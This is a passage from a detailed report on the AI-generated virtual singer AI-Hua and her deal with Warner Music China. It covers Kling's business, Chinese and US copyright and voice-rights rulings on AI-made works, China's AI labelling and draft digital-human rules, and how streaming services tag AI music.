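Warner and Dream Maker promised "ethical safeguards at the heart of all their projects" to protect human talent. They didn't specify any in the parts of the statement that Music Business Worldwide quotes, and "human talent" could mean the performers who play the characters, Warner's own singers or both. The performers have a particular reason to want details, because recordings of their voices and movements could help train a model to do their work. A useful safeguard would require that they consent to this use and are paid for it.

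The deal suggests that Warner is betting more on characters than on generative AI. It chose AI-Hua, Ha Jiang and Dream Maker, virtual artists that others had invented and that already had an audience, and offered to supply music and marketing. This is a fairly cheap way to find out which kind of virtual artist lasts. Sony's Japanese music company has gone further by running its own agency for virtual performers, VEE.

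### More songs than anyone can hear

Tencent Music's services received 107,000 new songs a day in 2025, up from 76,000 in 2024. At three minutes a song, one day's uploads would take more than seven months to play. Chen takes the upload figures from an industry white paper that Tencent Music helped to produce.

By December 2025, AI-generated songs made up 36.2 percent of new releases. If they made up the same share of daily uploads, that would be about 39,000 songs a day, more than the whole increase since 2024. This comparison is rough because it applies December's share to a figure for the year. It is also unclear how much of a song AI must make for Tencent Music to count it as AI-generated.

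With so many songs available, listeners can easily enjoy one and never find its maker again. A character makes the next song easier to recognize. Someone who swipes past AI-Hua's second video should recognize the woman in the white kung fu suit within a second, before hearing any music. That could help a lot on an app where viewers decide in moments whether to keep watching.

But a character may become valuable only after the songs do. Wang Yue told 音乐先声 that Ailee began as a digital figure to accompany his music, not as a complete virtual singer, and that she became more distinctive as he released more work and gained followers. AI-Hua had a striking look from the start but still has only one song, so Warner can't count on her appearance to keep people interested.

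The tools that helped Wu Zhiqi create AI-Hua also make the singer easier to copy. Anyone can give a video model a few stills from AI-Hua's video, describe a misty courtyard and ask for a similar heroine. The result might be crude, but the main elements of AI-Hua's style come from old films that everyone can watch. Wu Zhiqi's judgment about poses, pauses and empty space is harder to reproduce, though viewers who see a few seconds on a phone may not notice the difference.

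About 28,000 people took part in Douyin's contest for AI songs and virtual singers, which shows that making this kind of work is no longer rare. The number gives a rough idea of how many people could imitate AI-Hua, but the contest accepted songs in every style and doesn't show that any of them did. An imitator would have to win over people who remember AI-Hua, though a long wait for new songs makes that easier.

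Douyin used the contest to find talent as well as content. It decided who advanced by combining viewing figures, quality assessments and scores from people in the music industry. 音乐先声 compares this to A&R ("artists and repertoire"), the record company department that finds and develops performers. After Cheng Hailin's villager character, Shi Mancang, became popular, Douyin approached Cheng about developing the character and supporting his work. Bilibili and NetEase Cloud Music have also run AI music programmes.

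That could be a bigger threat to Warner than imitation. Douyin can see which characters are gaining followers before a record company hears of them, and it controls the recommendations that make them popular. Warner can still offer international distribution, experienced producers and duets with its human stars. Those services are more useful to a creator who wants a career outside one app, as Wu Zhiqi seems to.

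### What Kling gets out of it

Kling probably earned very little directly from AI-Hua. By the earlier rough calculation, even 30 attempts at every shot would have cost no more than about $700. The video is much more useful to the company as a demonstration that a director can use Kling to make a complete work that a major record company is willing to release.

Professionals are the most likely to care about that. At the end of 2025, Kling had more than 60 million users and annualized revenue (its latest monthly revenue multiplied by 12) of $240 million, or only about $4 per user a year. Sacra concludes that most of the money comes from a much smaller group of serious creators and businesses, including more than 30,000 enterprise clients. An advertising agency choosing a video service may learn more from a three-minute video with the same heroine throughout than from a spectacular five-second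 clip.

It is hard to tell whether AI-Hua brought Kling any customers. Kling's revenue in 2025 was 1.04 billion yuan, including 340 million in the last quarter, according to Caixin Global. In the first quarter of 2026, when AI-Hua's video was spreading, revenue rose to 650 million yuan, more than four times what it was a year earlier. But one director's video can't explain much of an increase that large. Growth was already fast in December, before her debut, and Kuaishou released Kling 3.0 in February.

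Sacra estimates that annualized revenue reached $500 million in March, or about $42 million for the month. This is consistent with Kuaishou's quarterly figure of 650 million yuan, about $94 million at the exchange rate Caixin used. January and February would then have averaged $26 million each, close to the rate reported for January.

Kuaishou now also has to convince outside investors. It developed Kling with its own money, but on 12 May 2026 it told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it planned to restructure Kling as a separately financed business. On 2 July, Kling signed agreements to raise about $2.79 billion at a valuation of $15 billion, excluding the new investment. The investors include affiliates of the Chinese technology companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Kuaishou had earlier explored a valuation of $20 billion.

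If the deals close on those terms, the new investors will own about 16 percent of the company, so Kling will be far from independent of Kuaishou. The valuation is 30 times Sacra's estimate of annualized revenue in March. Investors paying that much expect Kling to become a standard tool for film, advertising and other professional work, and videos like AI-Hua's help make that seem possible.

Kling can't be sure of keeping AI-Hua, however. ByteDance, the owner of Douyin, released its rival model Seedance 2.0 a month after her debut, and other companies offer several video models through one service. Wu Zhiqi could take his reference pictures of AI-Hua to any of them, and most viewers would probably never know he had switched.

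## Who owns the character, the video and the voice?

Wu Zhiqi could easily take AI-Hua to another video service, but whether he could take the character to another record company as easily depends on his contract with Warner Music China. Neither of them has published the contract.

Warner's January announcement described a collaboration, and its artwork showed AI-Hua joining the label. That would fit a sale of the character, a licence for a few years or a deal for a single song. It doesn't show who can approve her next release, who gets paid if she advertises shoes, or who keeps her if Wu Zhiqi and Warner fall out. Wu Zhiqi's writing credits don't settle this either, because the author of a song can sell the right to copy and perform it. (Chinese law doesn't let him sell the right to be named as its author.)

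### What there is to own

AI-Hua combines at least five things that the law treats separately, so they could have different owners.

| Asset | Protection in China | Main doubt in AI-Hua's case |
|---|---|---|
| Melody and lyrics | Copyright | Whether a song generator supplied any of them |
| Sound recording | A separate right for whoever produced it | Whether Warner or Wu Zhiqi holds it |
| Character design | Copyright in a work of art | How much of the design came from a person |
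| Video | Copyright in an audiovisual work | Whether Wu Zhiqi can document his choices |
| Voice | A real person's right in their own voice | Whose recordings trained the software |

The recording may be the safest of these for a record company. Chinese law lets the first maker of a sound recording stop others from copying it, without having to show originality. Even if a court decided that software had composed the song, the producer could probably still object when someone uploaded the same audio. AI-Hua has no rights of her own, including the performer's rights a human singer would have. If a guide singer recorded the vocal, that person may have performer's rights.

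A useful comparison for the character design is a case in the Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of eight AI cases. Several companies had jointly made two virtual humans, one of which had more than 4.4 million followers. A former employee of one of the companies sold models of both characters online. The court found that the characters were works of art because they didn't come directly from real people and showed the production team's own choices of line, colour and form. It compared the faces, hair, ornaments and clothes, and gave particular weight to how these were combined. The former employee had to pay damages and lost on appeal.

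Someone who copied AI-Hua's face, suit and bearing together would be in a similar position to that employee, though nobody can own a white kung fu suit on its own. Wu Zhiqi's claim could be weaker than the companies', however, if a generator supplied much of AI-Hua's face.

Someone who copied a character wouldn't escape liability by using AI. OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes a case about Medusa, a character from the Chinese fantasy series *Battle Through the Heavens*. A user trained a LoRA, a small add-on that teaches an image generator a new subject, to make pictures of her, then shared them. The court ordered the user to pay 50,000 yuan. It didn't hold the AI platform liable, because the platform had met its duty to take the material down.

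### How Chinese courts judge AI-generated work

A work has copyright in China only if a person created it, it is original, and it has a definite form of expression. Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026) takes these requirements from a commentary by officials of the Supreme People's Court. AI-generated pictures plainly have a form, so the arguments are about whether a person created them and whether they are original.

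The best-known decision is the Beijing Internet Court's *Li v Liu* (2023). On 24 February 2023, Li used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a photorealistic close-up of a young woman at dusk. Li posted it on RedNote two days later under the title "Tenderness Sent by the Spring Breeze". Liu cropped out Li's watermark and used the image to illustrate an online article.

The court looked at what Li had done between having the idea and choosing the final picture. Li selected a model, wrote prompts for what to include and leave out, set the parameters and adjusted them after seeing results. The judges considered this enough intellectual effort and found that the adjustments reflected Li's own taste. They ruled that Li was the author, since an AI model can't be one under Chinese law. Liu had to apologise and pay 500 yuan, or about $70, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing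 court's ruling that AI-generated content can be covered by copyright*.

The court also confirmed that changing a single prompt or parameter produced a different picture. This shows that Li's choices affected the result, but not how much Li controlled it, since a generator that starts from new random noise also gives a different picture when the user changes nothing.

Later claimants have had less success. Asia Business Daily's *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright* reports that a court in Zhangjiagang, Jiangsu province, rejected a designer's claim over images made only by entering prompts. The court found that the designer had contributed nothing creative.

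The Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim by Zhou, who had kept no records from when the picture was made and instead tried to recreate it with the same software during the lawsuit. According to SLW's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort*, the judges regarded this as a simulation after the event and wanted evidence of the original thinking, prompts, selection and changes.

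A Shanghai court dismissed a copyright claim over six sets of prompts written for the image generator Midjourney. The claimant had asked for jellyfish, koi and gem trees in the style of the Art Nouveau artist Alphonse Mucha, according to the National Law Review's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026). The court held that the prompts were unordered lists of common artistic terms and expressed only ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, according to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026). If Wu Zhiqi's prompts for AI-Hua are similar lists, such as "white kung fu suit, painted mountains, pink dusk", anyone who obtained them could probably use them.

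Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) concludes from such cases that Chinese courts have become stricter and now demand verifiable records. That seems right about evidence, but the courts haven't turned against AI-generated work in general. Makers of AI video have won several recent cases, usually with evidence of scripts and editing as well as prompts.

The most relevant case for AI-Hua involved a 47-episode drama, about an hour long in total, whose makers used AI for most of the pictures and voices. One day after its release in 2026, they found that another company had reposted every episode under a new title and inserted advertisements. Legal Daily's *改名"搬运"AI微短剧是否构成侵权？* (2026) describes how a court in Wuhan examined each stage of production. The makers had written the script, turned it into prompts for each shot, chosen the characters and settings, discarded clips that didn't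 fit, and edited, corrected and subtitled the rest. The court decided that the makers could foresee the finished work and had real control over it, so the drama was an audiovisual work with full copyright protection.

The makers received only 20,000 yuan, including their costs, or about 425 yuan per episode. Neither side had proved how much money the copying had cost or earned, so the court set the sum, considering the drama's length, how widely it had spread and when it was copied. In a similar case in Wuxi, reported in Index.vn's *User or AI as the author*, a video blogger called Li (not the owner of the dusk picture) won 100,000 yuan plus legal costs from someone who had reposted Li's AI videos. Copying can also be a crime. Mondaq's *China court decision on AI copyright creation and copying* describes defendants who recorded AI-made dramas from the screen in bulk and sold them cheaply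 online. The court rejected their argument that copyright didn't cover automated output.

The Supreme People's Court issued its first general rules for AI disputes in September 2026. 刘 (2026), in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, reports that the court postponed deciding whether AI output can have copyright and whether companies may train models on other people's work without permission. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, said that opinions on both questions had differed widely. The Wuhan ruling came from a district court, and judges elsewhere don't have to follow it.

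### One video or forty-five clips?

Wang Qian, a law professor at East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai, would give AI films less protection than the Wuhan court did. In *经过大量AI干预完成的短片是否属于作品？* (2026), he discusses *Paper Kite*, a short film whose makers generated more than ten times as much footage as they used. He argues that their selection and arrangement make the film a compilation, like an academic journal whose editors pick 10 articles from over 300 submissions. Uploading the whole film therefore infringes copyright, but taking a second or two doesn't, because in his view the individual AI-generated clips have no originality.

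This difference would matter a great deal for AI-Hua because short-video apps are full of excerpts, and people probably most want to copy the few seconds showing a tiger claw or a striking pose. On Wang Qian's view, Warner would have no copyright claim over a silent clip that short as a piece of film. A court that followed the Wuhan ruling could instead ask whether the excerpt was a substantial part of a protected work. On either view, a recognizable AI-Hua might also be protected as a character design.

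Wang Qian's argument is strongest when the maker only wrote a short prompt and kept the resulting clip. It is less convincing when a director planned the pose, supplied a still picture of it and repaired the result, because a journal editor doesn't usually give contributors such detailed direction.

Wu Zhiqi storyboarded poses, made repeated revisions and chose to use haze and empty space, which resembles the steps that persuaded the Wuhan court. He also told China Daily that AI-Hua wouldn't exist without his personal sense of what is beautiful. If he could prove all this, the finished video would probably be protected by copyright in China.

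But an interview isn't proof, because like Zhou's reconstruction, it describes the process after the event. The Wuhan judges advised creators to keep scripts, draft prompts, generation records, project files and evidence of first publication. Wu Zhiqi's RedNote demo from September 2025 would help as evidence of first publication, since it shows that AI-Hua existed before anyone could have copied her from Warner's video. The other records would have to come from his own files.

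### A weaker claim in the United States

An American court would normally apply American law to copying in the United States, even though Wu Zhiqi works in China. In the second part of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, the US Copyright Office (2025) concluded that prompts alone don't give a user enough control over the output to be its author, at least with the generators then available. The Office considers this true even when the user revises a prompt many times, but the Beijing court counted Li's repeated adjustments as evidence of authorship.

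People can still own what they contribute themselves. The Copyright Office recognises copyright in a person's drawing that remains visible in the AI's output, in creative changes made afterwards and in a creative arrangement of AI-generated material. In its 2023 decision on *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with pictures from Midjourney, it had already let the author keep copyright in the text and in the arrangement of words and pictures, but not in the pictures. SLW contrasts that decision with the Beijing court's protection of Li's picture.

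In a more extreme American case, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture with his software as its only author. A federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Thaler didn't name himself as author, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a director who says he controlled the software can be one.

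Under the Copyright Office's approach, Wu Zhiqi could probably claim the editing and arrangement of the video, but not most of the individual clips. If he drew AI-Hua by hand before giving the drawing to Kling, he might also own the parts of it that viewers can still see. If Kling or another generator produced her first portrait, someone in the United States could be largely free to make silent videos with a very similar character.

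The song gives Warner a better way to act against people who repost the video with its sound. Whoever wrote the lyrics and melody has copyright in them in both the United States and China, but this also depends on human authorship. How much of the song came from AI has not been disclosed.

### What Kling's terms add

Kuaishou claims no share of what customers make under 快手科技's *"可灵 AI"API 付费服务协议*, its Chinese contract for businesses that connect their own software to Kling. If a customer owns the rights in the material they upload, any rights in the output also belong to them. Kuaishou can't give customers a copyright that the law doesn't recognize, and they have to work out for themselves whether any rights exist. The clause doesn't mention output made from text alone.

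These customers may use the results commercially, at their own risk. They promise that their uploads don't infringe anyone's copyright, likeness or other rights, and they must compensate Kuaishou if it loses money because of a dispute over their use. Kuaishou's liability can't exceed what the customer paid in the previous six months. That might be a few hundred dollars for a music video, based on the rough cost calculation earlier, and would cover little of the customer's losses if a film studio sued.

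The accompanying privacy policy lets Kuaishou use uploads and output to improve its models, after removing anything that could identify a particular person. AI-Hua isn't a person, so it is unclear whether Kuaishou would remove her face. Customers can withdraw permission by email, and a director who wants to keep a character exclusive has good reason to do so.

Wu Zhiqi may have accepted different terms. People who subscribe through Kling's website accept a general user agreement, and Wu's title of "Kling AI Creator" might come with a separate contract. He hasn't said which terms applied.

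### How much of an old film can a director borrow?

Copyright protects particular expression, not style, so Wu Zhiqi didn't need permission to use soft focus, film grain, painted mountains or the general look of Shaw Brothers films. He would have needed permission to copy a specific character from one of those films or to recreate a scene with substantially the same sets, framing and action.

Generative AI makes accidental copying more likely, because a model can produce a close match to an existing image without identifying the source. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court found an AI platform liable because users who typed "Ultraman" could get pictures of the Japanese superhero, as Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) report in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*. Under the Supreme People's Court's new rules, 刘 explains, users also infringe copyright if they knew or should have known of an earlier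 work and used AI to make something substantially similar, unless an exception such as fair use applies. They can't avoid liability just by saying that the AI made it.

Wu Zhiqi has named the film stars and the animated series that influenced him, so he could hardly deny knowing their work. This is not a problem if he took only general methods, such as holding a pose before a blow. Published coverage of the video compares it with old films as a genre and doesn't identify a copied shot.

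Actors' faces have separate protection. In March 2026, the Beijing Internet Court ruled for an actress after AI was used to put her face on a character in a short drama. Two companies had to apologise publicly and compensate her, according to *Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute* (Cao, 2026).

An earlier decision by the same court shows how much of a person's video someone can copy without infringing that person's right to their likeness. Liao, who made videos in traditional Chinese costume, sued a company that had turned them into face-swapping templates. The templates kept Liao's make-up, hair, clothes, movements, lighting and cuts, but had different faces. The Beijing Internet Court held that the company hadn't infringed Liao's right to a likeness, because viewers would recognize someone else. But it held the company liable for processing Liao's facial data without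 consent, and noted that the videos' owner could sue separately over the use of the footage.

This makes AI-Hua's retro costume and lighting seem less risky. But the court added that a likeness can include a highly recognizable movement as well as a face, so a pose widely associated with Bruce Lee might be riskier than a generic kung fu stance. Chinese law also protects the personality interests of the dead.

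### Whose permission does a synthetic voice need?

China treats a voice as part of a person's identity, and its Civil Code applies the rules on likeness to it. Copyright doesn't protect the sound of a voice. In 2024, the Beijing Internet Court used the likeness rules in a case brought by a voice actor called Yin, whose voice had appeared in videos on several popular apps that she hadn't recorded.

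Yin had made recordings for a media company, which owned the copyright. That company gave the recordings to a software company, which used one of them to build a text-to-speech product. Other businesses then sold the product or used it in their services. The court found that the artificial voice matched Yin's so closely in tone, intonation and pronunciation that people could recognize her. Yin didn't have to be famous, because recognition by people in the relevant field can be enough.

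The court also held that owning a recording doesn't give the owner the right to make an AI version of the voice on it. It ordered the media company and the software company to pay damages. The downstream businesses didn't have to pay because they weren't at fault, although one had to apologise.

That part of the ruling is especially important for a record company like Warner, which owns a huge number of recordings but couldn't legally use them in China to build a recognizable AI version of a singer's voice without the singer's consent. If Warner bought a synthetic voice from a supplier in good faith, it might avoid damages but still be unable to safely sell a single made with that voice.

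Good faith may require some checking. In another case, a bookseller asked an online promoter to advertise its parenting books. The promoter's video used footage of a well-known education expert and an AI imitation of the expert's voice. The court held the bookseller jointly responsible because it profited from the video, could review it and hadn't reasonably checked whether the expert had agreed.

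The Supreme People's Court has since adopted a similar rule for the whole country. Under Article 4 of its September 2026 opinion, a person infringes someone's voice rights by training AI on that voice without consent and generating a recognizable imitation. People can also ask for a quick court order if they show that waiting would cause harm that is hard to repair. 人民法院报's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) describes the voice rule alongside similar rules on names and faces.

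The AI covers in Stefanie Sun's voice in 2023 show why a clear rule may not be enough. Proving that listeners recognized her would have been easy, since the uploaders used her name to attract them. But Si Xinying, a brand marketing specialist, told 王 that enforcing voice rights is technically difficult at almost every step and costs far more than it brings in. Recording contracts had generally not mentioned voice rights, and Si thought adding them to new contracts would be simple by comparison.

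In 2025, someone used AI to make a song called "街角的晚风" ("Evening Breeze on the Street Corner") in the voice of Jordan Chan, a Hong Kong singer and actor, and it became popular on Douyin. Da Dong of Taihe Music told 王 that Chan contacted the song's original author, bought the copyright and sang the song at his concerts in Ningbo and Xi'an.

Chan paid only for the song, since he already had the right to control his own voice. He could have tried to have the recording removed, but he would have lost a hit that audiences already associated with him. Buying the song made good sense for a star with money and concerts to fill. A session singer whose voice is cloned has neither, and may not find out about the cloning.

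Singers can also agree in advance to an AI version of themselves. Tencent Music and Wang Leehom's studio released an authorized AI version of him, which covered "Letting Go". He kept full ownership of the results.

None of the coverage cited here accuses AI-Hua of copying a particular singer. Even 王's article, which is about AI stealing voices, describes her as a success and doesn't suggest she sounds like anyone else. If her voice blends many singers' voices, listeners may not recognize any of them, which would make a claim under Article 4 difficult.

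That wouldn't necessarily make the voice lawful. Gou Bocheng, the lawyer who spoke to Wen Wei Po, said that for a new AI voice to be protected, the public must be unable to link it to a particular artist and its training material must come from lawful sources. Listeners can judge whether they recognise an artist in the voice, but only Wu Zhiqi, Warner or their software supplier could produce the records needed to check the training material.

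## What must listeners be told, and what do officials and streaming services require?

Since 1 September 2025, anyone who posts an AI-generated song or video on a Chinese service has had to declare that it is AI-generated. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, set this requirement in labelling measures it issued that March. Wu Zhiqi posted his demo, the first test of AI-Hua, on RedNote in September, so it came under the new rules.

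### Three parties with separate duties

The measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes generated or synthesized with AI. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an English translation of the text, distinguishes explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which are stored in a file's data. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438—2025, took effect on the same day and specifies what both kinds of label must contain.

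AI services such as Kling have to add the labels first. They must add a visible or audible label if their output could confuse the public. The standard lists synthetic voices, music, and video made from text or pictures among the typical cases. If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the service may provide one as long as its user agreement makes clear that the user then has to label the work. The service must keep a record for at least six months. This exception doesn't mention the hidden label, so a clip without a visible label should still have a hidden one.

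Platforms such as Bilibili must check the data in each uploaded file. If they find a hidden label, they tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they find none but the uploader declares that AI was used, they tell viewers that the content may be AI-generated. If they detect a visible label or other traces of AI, they mark the content as suspected AI-generated content.

Uploaders must declare AI-generated content and use the platform's labelling function. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label. The measures set no fines of their own, so the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities punish violations under existing rules.

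A company can have more than one of these roles. Kuaishou is an AI service when it runs Kling and a platform when it runs its short-video app. *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, an academic article on the labelling duties, criticises the measures for such overlaps, for uneven standards and for a lack of remedies. The lack of remedies could affect human musicians, because the measures give singers no procedure for removing the notice if a platform wrongly marks their own recordings as suspected AI.

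### Labelling a video made from 45 clips

A finished music video needs a written label at an edge or corner of its opening picture. The label must include "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, *rengong zhineng*, plus a word for "generated" or "synthesized". The height of the letters must be at least 5 percent of the picture's shortest side, which is 54 pixels in a 1080p video, and the label must stay on screen for at least two seconds.

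A two-second label takes up only about 1 percent of a three-minute video, which a director who cares about empty space in the frame can accept. But if someone reposts a ten-second fight from the video, the clip probably won't include the label. The standard allows more labels in the middle and at the end but doesn't require them.

The hidden label is a short line of text in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the pictures and sound. It contains the name or code of the AI service and a unique number for the content. When someone uploads the file, the platform adds its own name and number. The label also includes a value that shows whether the content is AI-generated (1), possibly AI-generated (2) or suspected of being AI-generated (3).

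This works well for a single clip that goes straight from Kling to Bilibili. A director who assembles 45 clips in an editing program starts with 45 production numbers, but the standard allows only one hidden label in the finished file. The standard doesn't specify which number to keep, or what to do if the clips came from different AI services.

The editing program may also drop the metadata when it saves the new file. A director who then declares the video AI-generated will get only the weaker notice that it may be AI-generated. This is an odd result for an honest uploader, but the platform has reason to be cautious because it has only the uploader's word.

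Hidden labels are also easy to lose. Recording AI-Hua's video from a screen makes a new file without the original metadata. Digital watermarks, which are signals inside the picture or sound, can survive some copying, but the measures only encourage AI services to use them.

### Labelling a synthetic voice that people have edited

For audio, the standard allows a spoken announcement or a rhythm of short–long, short–short, which is Morse code for "AI". Either can come at the beginning, middle or end. A four-syllable announcement lasts 1.5 to 2 seconds at the standard's normal speaking speed. A music service doesn't have to interrupt the song, because the measures also allow a clear notice in the app. The standard's example is a notice next to the audio player.

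Human editing doesn't remove the duty to label. The measures don't set a minimum share of AI content or exempt work that a person corrected by hand. If an AI model produced AI-Hua's voice, the song would need a label even if her vocal producer had adjusted every syllable. It would also need one if a guide singer recorded the vocal and software then used AI to replace the tone.

The type of software could matter more. The measures apply to content made "using AI technology", and the oldest singing synthesizers join recorded fragments without an AI model. A song made that way might fall outside the measures, even if listeners couldn't tell it from an AI-generated one. Nobody has disclosed which kind of software Wu Zhiqi's team used.

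The video is a simpler case because its pictures are AI-generated, whatever the origin of the voice. Published coverage doesn't describe the labels on AI-Hua's song or video on any Chinese or foreign service, so whether they comply is unknown. Neither her name nor the credit "Kling AI Creator" in the video's description would be enough as a label on its own, because both contain "AI" but no word for "generated" or "synthesized".

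### Draft rules for digital humans

A second set of Chinese rules would go further. The Cyberspace Administration published draft measures on digital humans on 3 April 2026. Tang (2026) reported in *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* that the public could comment until 6 May. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) lists processing those comments as the next stage. In August 陈 (2026), in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*, was still urging the government to put the rules into effect, and the government does not appear to have issued a final version.

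The draft defines a digital human as a virtual figure that simulates human appearance and has features such as a voice, behaviour, the ability to interact or a personality. A person or a computer can drive it. AI-Hua and KONG, whose movements come from a human performer, both fit this definition. Datouzhen doesn't seem to fit because the account has no visual character.

The biggest practical change would be a constant on-screen label. The lawyer 黄 (2026) writes in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议* that Article 13 would require a prominent notice containing the words "digital human" (数字人) wherever and for as long as the figure appears. Providers, users and platforms would all be responsible for it. The two-second notice in AI-Hua's video would have to stay up for more than three minutes, over the pale sky that Wu Zhiqi left empty.

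The draft might not treat a finished music video this way. It regulates digital human "services", a word that suits a livestream or an on-screen shop assistant better than a short film. But 黄 includes short videos and advertisements among the uses that retailers should check, and counts figures that can't interact as one type of digital human. A cautious record company would probably follow the stricter reading.

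Wu Zhiqi and Warner would most likely be "service users", the draft's term for people and organizations that use digital human services to make or publish content. 黄 writes that users, like providers, would need systems for monitoring risks, handling emergencies and reviewing content, along with enough staff and technology to run them. They would also have to keep logs.

A major record company can meet these requirements more easily than an individual director using Kling. CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), by a partner at a Chinese law firm, calls the draft's approach to platforms "one-size-fits-all". It recommends lighter duties for smaller companies and for individuals working on personal creative projects.

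Fines would start at 10,000 yuan and reach 100,000 (about $14,000) for serious violations or a refusal to correct them. They could be twice as high if someone's life or health were harmed. These sums wouldn't worry Warner much, but a provider that finds a significant risk would also have to suspend or end the service and deregister the virtual human, which is a more serious threat. A label could lose the accounts where fans follow a character it had spent years building.

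陈 reads the draft as placing final responsibility on whoever actually controls the digital human when something goes wrong. This rule is fairly simple to apply to AI-Hua, because Wu Zhiqi chose her poses and Warner released the result. It is harder to apply to Yuri, whose creator, Zhao Hanqing, told Wen Wei Po that a large language model generates her daily posts according to her personality, without people prescribing them. A sensible court would probably still hold her operators responsible, since they chose the model, published the posts and could have switched her off.

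Another set of rules, in force since 15 July 2026, covers AI services that offer sustained emotional interaction. According to 香港中通社 (2026), in *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法*, providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI and show reminders, such as pop-ups, to people who seem to be growing too dependent. These rules don't apply to AI-Hua as long as she exists only in finished videos, but they would if Warner let fans chat with an AI version of her as a companion.

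### Yuri's Digital Artist Card

On 11 June 2026, officials in Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the south-east of the city, gave Yuri a "Digital Artist Card" and a certificate admitting her to a regulatory sandbox. The sandbox lets a company test a new business under close supervision before formally entering the market. Beijing Municipal Government's *Digital Humans Now Permitted for Commercial Shows* (2026) describes the card as the first of its kind in China and the sandbox as a route to commercial performances by digital humans.

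The pilot seems to address a practical gap, since organizers of commercial shows in China normally have to name the performers and prove who they are, and a generated character has no identity card. Yuri had already received what the city calls China's first identity certification for a digital idol. The two documents give officials a registered performer they can approve and, if necessary, suspend.

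Before admitting a digital human, a panel checks who owns the rights in the character, whether its AI model could produce unacceptable content, and whether the operators can run a show safely. The authorities then monitor performances in real time, with alerts and rapid human intervention if there is a problem. Nobody can know in advance what a model will generate when Yuri talks to an audience, so these performances need much closer supervision than AI-Hua's music video, which Warner could watch in full before releasing it.

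The Beijing Municipal Government says only that a team with technical and commercial experience runs Yuri. It doesn't name the person or company responsible for a performance. The card can't make Yuri legally responsible, since she isn't a person. If she insulted someone on stage, the victim would have to pursue the operators, the organizer or both.

The card's geographical reach is also unclear. The announcement describes a pilot in one development zone and doesn't mention recognition elsewhere, so it doesn't explain what permission Yuri needed for her September concert in Shanghai. (It credits her with more than one million followers, whereas China Daily counted nearly 800,000 four months later. The two may have included different services.)

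AI-Hua doesn't need a card to appear on Bilibili or NetEase. If Warner wanted to put her on a stage in Beijing E-Town, the ownership check could be the hardest part, because Warner and Wu Zhiqi would have to show officials who owns what.

### What the streaming services ask for

Chinese music services must follow the labelling measures, but they can set their own payment terms. Tencent Music pays independent makers of AI works only through its Qimingxing channel. NetEase offers bonuses for AI songs and, according to 王, an AI songwriting tool called Tianyin.

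王 argues that Qimingxing's release fee and separate pool of money reduce the flood of AI songs to some extent and help select better ones. The fee probably does discourage people who upload hundreds of songs in the hope that one succeeds, but a maker's willingness to pay doesn't show how good the song is. The fee also gives independent musicians a reason to hide their use of AI, since a song that passes as human-made can earn ordinary income. It buys an exclusive release, which wouldn't suit AI-Hua because her song is already on NetEase.

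Since March 2024, YouTube has required uploaders to disclose AI-generated content that viewers could mistake for real people, places or events. It exempts plainly unrealistic content, such as animation. AI-Hua looks enough like a filmed actress that her video probably needs the disclosure, although an uploader could argue that the painted mountains make it plainly unrealistic. If the uploader doesn't add the label, YouTube can add it, and it has told creators that disclosure won't reduce a video's audience or income.

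Spotify announced in September 2025 that it would show AI use in a song's credits, based on information from record companies and distributors. The credits can show whether AI was used for vocals, instruments or post-production. Spotify said they were meant to inform listeners and were not a reason to recommend a song less. Apple Music introduced similar tags in March 2026, with separate ones for the recording, composition, artwork and music video. It also relies on record companies and distributors to declare AI use.

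In June 2025, Deezer began tagging albums containing songs that its own software identifies as fully AI-generated, whether or not they are declared as such. It leaves those songs out of its automatic recommendations and editorial playlists, and it doesn't pay royalties on streams it judges to be fraudulent. The software detects traces of song generators such as Suno's, so it might not flag a human arrangement with one synthetic voice.

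Services revise these policies often, so the table gives the date of each.

| Service | Is labelling compulsory? | Who declares? | How is it checked? | Effect on pay or recommendations | Policy as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Music | Yes, under Chinese rules | Uploader | File data and traces of AI, as the rules require | No income in ordinary channels; bonuses in the AI channel | July 2026 |
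| NetEase Cloud Music | Yes, under Chinese rules | Uploader | File data and traces of AI, as the rules require | Separate AI bonuses | July 2026 |
| Apple Music | Optional at launch | Record company or distributor | Relies on the declaration | None announced | March 2026 |
| YouTube | Yes, for realistic content | Uploader | YouTube can add a label itself | None from disclosure | March 2024 |
| Spotify | No | Record company or distributor | Relies on the declaration | None from disclosure | September 2025 |
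| Deezer | Deezer adds the label | Nobody has to | Detection software | Not recommended; no pay for fraudulent streams | June 2025 |

Warner, or a distributor acting for it, would make the declarations for AI-Hua on Spotify and Apple Music. Listeners abroad therefore depend on Warner, which has published very little about how it made the vocal.

### One label for many kinds of work

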